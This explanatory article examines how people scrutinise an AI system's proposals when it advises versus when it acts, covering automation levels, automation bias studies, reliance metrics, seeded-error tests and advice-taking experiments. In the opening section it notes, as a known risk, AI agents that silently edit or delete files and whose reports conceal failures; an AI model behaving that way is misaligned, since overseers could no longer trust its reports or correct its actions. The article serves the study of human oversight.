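# How people scrutinise an AI system's proposals when it advises and when it acts

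## The roles an AI system can have, from adviser to actor

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches and checks what the system does, and can correct or stop it. Pilots have overseen autopilots for decades, and much of the research on how well people do it comes from cockpits. Companies now apply the same arrangement to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or moving data. Human oversight is also one of the main safeguards in the European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The Act requires overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine.

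A "human in the loop" can have quite different jobs. A proposal is anything an AI system puts forward for a person to accept or refuse, whether it is a recommendation, a plan or an action the system is about to take. In the adviser role, the AI recommends, and nothing happens unless a person decides and acts. In the actor role, the AI carries out the action itself, while a person approves it beforehand, can stop it, or reviews it afterwards. Scrutiny means checking that could reveal an error, and a person can click "yes" without doing any. Does a person scrutinise a proposal more carefully when the AI advises or when it acts, and what changes the answer?

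### One deletion, six arrangements

Suppose a company wants to clear out old customer records. Its AI system has found 1,200 customers who have bought nothing for seven years. Sixty of them have open warranty claims, but those claims sit in a separate support database that the system did not consult. So the proposal to delete all 1,200 is mostly right and partly wrong, and a good check would find the sixty. The company could give the system any of these roles:

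1. The AI shows information. The person sees a list of customers, sorted by date of last purchase. They have to decide what counts as old, pick the records and delete them by hand. Nothing has happened yet, so there is nothing to undo.
2. The AI recommends an action. The person sees a recommendation to delete these 1,200 records. They still have to run the deletion, and they can drop the idea at any point before that. Working in the database might bring a warranty claim into view, though nothing guarantees it.
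3. The AI submits a plan. The person sees a sequence (export a copy, delete the records, delete the copy after thirty days) and says yes or no to the whole of it. After a yes the system does the work. Someone who keeps watching can halt it between steps, and someone who has left has thirty days in which to restore the copy.
4. The AI asks approval for each action. The person sees a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action, here a command that deletes every record with a last purchase before a certain date. The work waits for an answer. The person can refuse this command but cannot take back the ones they have already allowed. The command contains a date and no customers.
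5. The AI acts unless stopped. The person sees a notice that the deletion will run at six o'clock. If something is wrong they have to notice it and cancel in time. After six they depend on a backup.
6. The AI acts and a person reviews afterwards. The person sees a report that the system has deleted 1,200 records, and has to judge it against records that are no longer in the live database. Whether they can undo anything depends on the backup, and on whether other systems, such as a mailing firm's, have already copied the deletion.

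Showing information and recommending are adviser roles, and the rest are actor roles. In approval before action, the AI waits for a person to approve a plan or a single command. Aviation researchers call this management by consent. In supervision by exception, which they call management by exception, the AI goes ahead unless a person steps in. Review afterwards also needs a truthful record. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, and agents whose reports conceal failures, among the known risks. In those cases the reviewer may never find out about the changes or failures.

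### What changes along the way

The AI's role affects what happens if the person does nothing. When a system mistakenly proposes deleting 1,200 records while the person is at lunch, the records are kept if the system has to wait for approval. The same system making the same mistake would delete them if it were set up to act unless stopped.

In practice, the line between a system that needs approval and one that acts unless stopped is less firm. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of agents approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention. A user who clicks "yes" out of habit is more or less letting the system act unless stopped. A right to veto is also of little use without enough time to use it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) gives the example of Patriot missile operators, who had ten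 seconds to veto the computer's solution.

The AI system's role also changes how much of the problem the person works through before seeing a proposal. A person given only a list of dates must decide what "old" means, and might well ask whether any of these customers still has business with the company, which would lead them to the sixty. If the AI recommends deletion, it has already answered the question wrongly, and the person has to think of reopening it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

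According to Mitchell and colleagues, someone approving an agent's commands has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. They argue that current interfaces do not support this work. People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do. The approver is usually also the user, who wants the job finished.

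The default and the amount of prior thinking usually change together, so they are easy to confuse, but they can vary separately. A manager who wrote the seven-year rule last week and now approves the command has thought about the problem more than a colleague who had not considered it before receiving the recommendation, even though the manager is dealing with an actor and the colleague with an adviser. If an experiment compares advisers with actors without holding prior thinking constant, either the default or the prior thinking could explain its result.

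### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were classifying these arrangements long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a decision. Their original table filled three pages. Later writers usually condense it to something like this:

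| Level | What the computer does | In the records example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person works alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Delete, archive, anonymise or keep |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Delete or archive |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends deletion |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Submits a plan, or asks approval for each action |
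| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Deletes at six o'clock unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Deletes and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Deletes and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it | Reports only what its settings flag |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person | Deletes without any report |

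At level 5 the system waits for the person's approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. The scale is coarse in places. Approving a whole plan and approving one command are both level 5, although the person sees very different things. The scale barely covers showing information, because it mostly concerns choosing an action and doing it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different level. A hospital might let a machine produce the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Researchers use "degree of automation" for the combination of how far along the stages a machine goes and how much authority it has. Pooled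 experiments suggest that harm from a failure becomes most likely once the machine moves from analysing information to selecting an action.

The stages also help to locate a mistake. In the records example, the system gathers purchase dates, works out which customers are dormant, chooses deletion over archiving, and runs the command. It made its mistake while acquiring information, when it didn't check the support database. The permission prompt appears just before the deletion and shows a command with nothing visibly wrong in it, so a reviewer can read the command carefully and still miss the sixty customers.

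Once a machine carries out the action, the person's job changes but doesn't necessarily get easier. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) uses a list of five things that a supervisor of automation does: plan, teach (give the system its instructions), monitor, intervene, and learn for the next time. Each can fail separately. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew had a sensible plan but gave the autopilot a different instruction. Olson recounts that they tried to enter a descent angle, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

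Olson also reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to step in when they should have. This is partly because pilots now check the instruments they expect to change instead of scanning all of them. For example, in some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the vertical constraints already in the flight plan. Pilots do not expect this deletion, so they often do not look for it and miss it.

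### Automation bias

Psychologists call part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong proposal without checking it against other available evidence, even when that evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice that something needs doing because the machine did not point it out. Following the AI's recommendation to delete the sixty customers with warranty claims would be an error of commission. If the system had also overlooked 300 records that the company was obliged to delete, and nobody noticed, that would be an error of omission.

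Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

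Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They put the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent, when it was really 94, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints, though this correlation does not show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

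The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. They got about eleven more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious those six errors are, since a simple count gives a missed engine fire the same weight as a late radio call.

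Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they had heard beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

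In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error. After training that explained both kinds, students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but omissions did not change significantly.

The aid in these student experiments was an adviser. It told people what to press, and they pressed it. The results show that advice can get very little scrutiny, but they cannot show whether an actor would get more or less. The two errors also look different once the AI acts. If the records will go at six unless someone objects, a person accepts the wrong proposal by doing nothing, so overreliance (accepting a proposal that is wrong) looks like an omission from the outside. This may partly explain the shift that Olson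 reports, because he uses "commission" for a wrong control action, and a pilot who seldom handles the controls has few chances to make one.

People might scrutinise an AI system's proposals more closely when it advises, because someone who has to delete records themselves must at least open the database and will be responsible for the result. They might instead scrutinise proposals more closely when the system acts, because a prompt to approve the deletion of 1,200 records makes the consequence hard to overlook. A recommendation can feel harmless by comparison, since someone must make another decision before anything is deleted. Approval logs cannot settle the question, because they record the same click whether the person read every line or none.

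## How to measure whether a reviewer is checking

An approval log could show whether people check proposals only if it also recorded which ones were wrong. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. By that standard, a reviewer who is present and has a veto must also respond differently to wrong proposals than to right ones. Most of the measures below quantify that difference.

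### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose an AI agent sends someone 1,000 permission prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous actions, and the person refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all 10 dangerous actions or none of them. Someone who refused 30 prompts at random would have about a 74% chance of approving all 10 dangerous actions.

| What the reviewer does | Dangerous actions caught | Approval rate | Correct answers |
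|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the 10 dangerous actions and 20 safe ones | 10 of 10 | 97% | 98% |
| Refuses 30 safe actions | 0 of 10 | 97% | 96% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 of 10 | 100% | 99% |

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is an even worse measure here, because a reviewer who reads nothing gets the best score. Researchers still use it often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy. Eight reported the "agreement fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's. When a reviewer can only say yes or no, this fraction is the approval rate.

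A high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a perfect reviewer would approve everything from an agent that proposed nothing dangerous. The rate can also fall because the agent has got worse, even if the reviewer is checking in the same way as before.

### Overreliance, underreliance and the first answer

Wrong proposals and right proposals need separate rates:

overreliance rate = wrong proposals accepted ÷ all wrong proposals

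underreliance rate = right proposals refused ÷ all right proposals

The detection rate is 100% minus the overreliance rate.

Say a clerk decides whether to delete or keep each of 100 old customer records, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI is right about 80 records and wrong about 20.

| | Clerk's first answer was right | Clerk's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
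| AI right | 60 records; clerk keeps all 60 answers | 20 records; clerk switches on 12 |
| AI wrong | 10 records; clerk keeps 8 answers and switches on 2 | 10 records; clerk keeps all 10 answers |

The clerk accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations, so the underreliance rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. They also accept 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so the overreliance rate is 60%. That rate overstates how much the AI misled the clerk, because the clerk had already made the same mistake alone on ten of those twelve records, and the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one on only two.

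For this reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The clerk scores 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, on relative AI reliance and 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, on relative self-reliance. These figures describe the AI's influence on the clerk but not how well the clerk protects the company, because they leave out the ten records that both the clerk and the AI got wrong, and those mistakes also harm the company.

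The two figures also need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI adviser that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. People therefore gave up 28.13% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which is almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem mostly to have kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87% and relative self-reliance was 69.45%, so the gap between switching to right and to wrong advice grew from about 1.5 points to 8. That is some evidence of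 better judgement, though the rise in AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of overreliance because it judges a decision by its outcome. A person who sees no sign of error acts sensibly in following a system that is right 95% of the time, even when its advice turns out to be wrong. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splitting the shortfall into reliance loss (following the AI too often or too rarely overall) and discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases).

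The clerk finished with 80 right answers. If the information on the screen were enough to settle every disagreement, an ideal clerk would follow the AI on 20 of the 30 disputed records and finish with 90. The real clerk followed it on 14, and choosing the best 14 would have brought the total to 84. So six of the ten missing answers are reliance loss and four are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. The participants relied on the AI too much, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

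When the answer is a number, researchers often use weight on advice instead, as Haduong and Smith (2024) note in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. It comes from judge-adviser experiments, in which people give an estimate, see advice, and give a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a manager guesses that 1,000 records are due for deletion, the AI suggests 1,200, and the manager settles on 1,050, the weight on the advice is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. The manager's weight is 0.25 whether the right number was 1,050 or 700, so the weight alone doesn't show whether the manager checked the advice. To measure checking, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to good advice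 with the weight they give to bad advice.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may accept wrong proposals because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they are inclined to approve almost anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Psychologists use it to study tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was present, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

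The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Right proposals make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer accepts whatever clears some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of right proposals that the reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong ones:

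d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting proposals in general. Both formulas assume that the two groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people in a memory test. The first says "old" to 84% of the faces they saw earlier and to 16% of new faces. The second says "old" to 98% and 50%. The first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. They differ only in their criterion, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second.

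If these two people reviewed the 1,000 permission prompts at the same rates, the stricter one would let through one or two of the ten dangerous actions and refuse about 158 safe ones. The more lenient one would let through five and refuse about 20. Which reviewer is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the best criterion as the one with the highest expected payoff. If approving a dangerous action is a hundred times as bad as refusing a safe one, a reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of danger is above roughly 1%.

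Suppose people accept 90% of right proposals and 60% of wrong ones when an AI recommends them, but 75% and 36% when the same AI asks for permission to act. In both roles d′ is 1.03, so people are no better at telling wrong proposals from right ones when the AI acts. They are only warier of every proposal, which moves the criterion from −0.77 to −0.16. This wariness raises the detection rate from 40% to 64%, and a manager might well mistake the increase for more careful checking.

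A change of role could easily have this effect, because a permission prompt may make people more cautious without giving them any more information about the sixty customers. Showing the warranty claims next to the customers' names would raise sensitivity in either role. The role itself might also affect sensitivity, if people see the claims when they do the deletion by hand.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used signal detection to analyse ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. In one dataset, on fake hotel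 reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. Berger and colleagues point out that those people could have done much better simply by following the AI more often. That would have raised their accuracy without any more checking.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in the criterion.

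### Running a seeded-error test

H and F are hard to measure in everyday work because nobody knows in advance which proposals are wrong. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by placing known mistakes among real proposals.

1. Choose mistakes that the system could plausibly make and that the reviewer could find with the information they have. Include different kinds. A deletion command with the wrong date tests whether someone reads the command, whereas the sixty warranty customers test whether they look beyond it.
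2. Write down beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who refuses a command because they dislike its formatting has not found the wrong date, so record their reasons as well.
3. Make the seeded proposals look like all the others, and block them from running if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not when.
4. Have an expert check the ordinary proposals in the sample, since some may contain real mistakes.
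5. Count refusals of right proposals too.

The test doesn't work without that last count, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded error. The encyclopedia calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in research. In its example, a person who says "yes" to all 25 faces they saw earlier may have an excellent memory or none at all.

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors and accepts 171 of 180 correct proposals. F is 30% and H is 95%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a criterion of about −0.6. If the reviewer had caught all 20 errors, F would be zero and d′ could not be calculated, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total for both rates, which makes F 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. *Weighing votes in human-machine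 collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) instead replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 ÷ n, here 2.5%. Either method gives a d′ of about 3.6, but this depends heavily on the correction, so the exact figure is not reliable.

Small tests are also very uncertain. Fourteen out of 20 is a detection rate of 70%, but a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of 48% to 85%. For an observed share p in n trials, its limits are

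[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is now simply the number 1.96. A reviewer with this result may miss half of all errors or only one in seven. With 140 caught out of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%.

Comparing two roles takes even more data. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 errors when the AI asks for approval and 10 of 20 when it recommends, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of recommending to 45 in favour of asking. These calculations also treat every seeded error as an independent trial. Researchers learn little about other reviewers by showing one person twenty errors, or about other mistakes by repeating the same one twenty times.

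A test can also overstate how carefully reviewers check. If one proposal in ten contains a planted mistake but the real rate is one in a hundred, reviewers may be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day.

### Time, clicks, gaze and self-reports

Review time is most useful for showing that a reviewer did not check. Someone who approves a forty-line script in two seconds has not read it. A long review time could mean careful reading, confusion or a phone call. In an experiment by Haduong and Smith, people judged hotel reviews with an AI's advice and earned a bonus for right answers. They averaged 30 seconds per review both in this condition and in one where they lost money for wrong answers. With the penalty, however, their relative self-reliance, which measures how well they resisted wrong advice, was 6% lower when the AI gave no explanation and 8% lower when it gave one in ordinary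 language.

Clicks can show whether someone opened the evidence. In the records example, a reviewer who never opened the support database almost certainly didn't check for warranty claims, but one who did may have looked up the wrong customers. Eye tracking gives finer detail but has the same limitation. It can show that a programmer never looked at the line with the mistake, but not whether a programmer who looked at it understood it.

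Self-reports are weaker evidence because people may say they check more carefully than they do, as did the pilots who acted on the false fire warning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Asking people is still a good way to find out why they skipped a check, because logs don't record their reasons.

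### Comparing advice and action on one scale

Weight on advice, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can only be measured if people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer. That works when the AI is an adviser, but people who approve an agent's commands don't normally write their own version first. Requiring them to do so would make them think about the task beforehand, which would make it harder to compare the AI's roles as adviser and agent.

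H and F can be calculated without a first answer, so d′ and c can be used for every role, provided that acceptance is defined the same way throughout. A proposal counts as accepted if it takes effect, or stays in effect, because of what the person did or failed to do.

| Role of the AI | The person accepts the proposal if they |
|---|---|
| Recommends an action | Carry it out |
| Submits a plan or asks approval for an action | Say yes |
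| Acts unless stopped | Do not cancel in time |
| Acts, with review afterwards | Leave the result standing |

For a fair comparison, researchers should assign people to roles at random and give them the same proposals, information and time. If the review comes after the AI has acted, they also need to record whether the reviewer could still undo the damage.

Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have mostly used these measures on classification tasks with one right answer, while the output of generative AI often has no single right answer. An agent's plan, for example, may have two sound steps and one harmful one. One workable rule is to count the mistake as caught if the harmful step never runs, even if the reviewer edits the plan and approves the rest.

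Under this definition, if an AI acts unless stopped, a reviewer who is at lunch has accepted every proposal, right or wrong. Their sensitivity (d′) for that hour is zero, however well they would have judged the proposals had they been there. A low d′ in this role can therefore mean poor judgement or absence, and a researcher needs the time and click records to tell which.

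## How people weigh an AI system's advice

When an AI system only advises, its proposals take effect only if a person accepts them, so experiments on advice can study people's judgement without also having to ask whether a reviewer was present. People in these experiments tend to stick to their own answers even when the adviser is better than they are. This seems to contradict the work on automation bias, in which Skitka's students made obvious mistakes by following a machine.

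### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of the evidence comes from the judge-adviser experiment, a design that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, credit to a 1995 article by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. One of their own versions had 202 participants and three steps:

1. The participant, or judge, looks at a photograph of a man and estimates his weight.
2. The participant reads that an adviser puts it at 163 pounds.
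3. The participant gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. An accurate answer earns a place in a draw for $10.

Some participants read that the estimate of 163 came from an algorithm, and the others read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 people's estimates. Everyone saw the same number, so if one group changed their answers more than the other, it was because of the label.

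According to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), the average weight on advice is usually 0.2 to 0.3, meaning that people move 20% to 30% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. A judge whose first estimate is 150 pounds would end up at 153 or 154.

The right weight depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the judge and the adviser are both right on average and their errors are unrelated, with variance s² for the judge and a² for the adviser. A final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w then has an error variance of

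(1 − w)² × s² + w² × a²

which is smallest when w = s² ÷ (s² + a²). If the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5, and it halves the judge's variance. A weight of 0.3 leaves 58% of it, so discounting an equal costs something but not a great deal. The cost grows with the quality of the adviser. If the advice is the average of 314 people who are each as good as the judge, the best weight is almost 1.

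Logg and colleagues compared how much weight people gave to advice from a person and from an algorithm, in an experiment with 671 people. Those who read that the advice came from one randomly chosen person gave it a weight of 0.24. Those who read that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates gave it more weight, 0.34, but this was still only about a third of what it deserved.

An average weight also doesn't show how each person used the advice. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a judge sometimes declines the advice, sometimes adopts it outright and sometimes compromises. An average of 0.3 could come from seven people in ten ignoring the advice and three adopting it outright, with nobody compromising. People can't compromise when the choice is between deleting a record and keeping it.

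### Why people keep their first answer

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. They attributed this to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. For example, a clerk who has marked a customer as active remembers the phone call behind that decision but does not know the reasons for a recommendation to delete the customer.

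This can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, people rated their confidence in their own estimate of an American state's rank for air traffic, and in another participant's, before they had made an estimate or seen the data for it. They were more confident in their own, at 2.86 against 2.53 on a five-point scale. They had no private reasons to remember at that point, so overconfidence fits this result better.

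Discounting advice might also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that outside the laboratory, trusting too easily can turn out very badly. Laboratory advice is usually honest and good, but participants cannot be sure of that. Whether discounting is a mistake therefore depends on the advisers a person normally meets, which is hard to settle by experiment.

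Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain reputations quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. They studied human advisers, but a well-known series of experiments found a similar, stronger effect for algorithms.

### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave 361 people the application data of past business students and asked them to forecast each student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

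People who had seen the model forecast chose it less often, although it was more accurate than people were. Among participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. The pattern held in an air-traffic task, where the model made about half as much error as people. Across all five studies (2,367 participants), 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

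People also had less confidence in the model after seeing it forecast. In the first study, those who had seen neither forecaster rated the model 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen only the model rated it 2.49. People's confidence in themselves fell from 2.70 to 2.47 after they saw their own mistakes, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

It was reasonable for participants to think less of the model. Betting on it would have earned them $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five of its forecasts came within five points of the correct answer. But they were wrong in how they compared it with themselves, because their own forecasts would have earned only $1.38. They seem to have expected near perfection from the model and much less from themselves.

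Some of that leniency may be towards oneself more than towards humans in general. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant. Seeing the other person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person from 3.11 to 2.79, a statistically significant drop this time. The drop for the model was only a little larger, from 3.30 to 2.86. Even so, seeing the human err did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human, so leniency towards oneself does not fully explain why people treat the human and the model differently.

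### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference among people who had not seen the adviser make any mistakes. In each of these experiments the advice was identical and only the label differed:

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
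| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight again, with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

They also described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly from the field of judgement and decision making, who predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight. Algorithm aversion had become widely accepted, even though Dietvorst and colleagues had claimed only that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err.

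To connect the two lines of work, Logg and colleagues reused the air traffic task with 403 people and showed them no past performance. Among those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% let the algorithm determine their pay, compared with 66% among those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. A majority of both groups therefore trusted the algorithm at the outset.

### When people follow a machine and when they don't

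These results are fairly consistent. People are initially willing to use an algorithm, but less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and less still once they have seen it make a mistake. However, Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people still preferred the answers of a computer "expert system" after seeing it make errors.

The task also affects how people weigh advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of 120 articles, describes an experiment in which people preferred a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face and an AI adviser for arithmetic. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea using identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Participants marked a point on a scale between two possible answers, saw the advice, and could then move their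 mark. They all read that the adviser was 80% accurate and did not learn during the experiment whether any answer was right.

| Task | Share who thought AI would do better than people | Gain in accuracy from "human" advice | Gain in accuracy from "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the period of a painting | 67% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Name the city in a photograph | 62% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
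| Guess a person's income bracket | 66% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spot sarcasm in online posts | 20% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

On the first three tasks people responded more often to advice labelled as coming from an AI, and on the sarcasm task they responded more often to advice labelled as human. When they moved their mark, they moved it about as far under either label. The label therefore affected whether people used the advice at all, which reflects their willingness to use it more than how they checked it. On the sarcasm task, people used the "human" advice more often but gained nothing extra from it, which Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute to the advice being wrong on more questions in that task.

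The two famous experiments also differed in how much control people kept, which bears directly on the difference between advising and acting. Logg's judges made their own final estimates, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, and those who chose the model could not overrule it when a forecast looked absurd. That is closer to handing over the job than to taking advice. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Apparent distrust of a machine's judgement may therefore be partly reluctance to give up the final decision. A system that only advises leaves that decision to people, so it probably meets less resistance than one whose actions they cannot veto. None of these experiments compared the two roles directly,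 and the 2024 review deliberately left out systems that act by themselves or act until someone overrides them.

### Professionals and wrong advice

Experts do not always use advice better than the public. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts about the world. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

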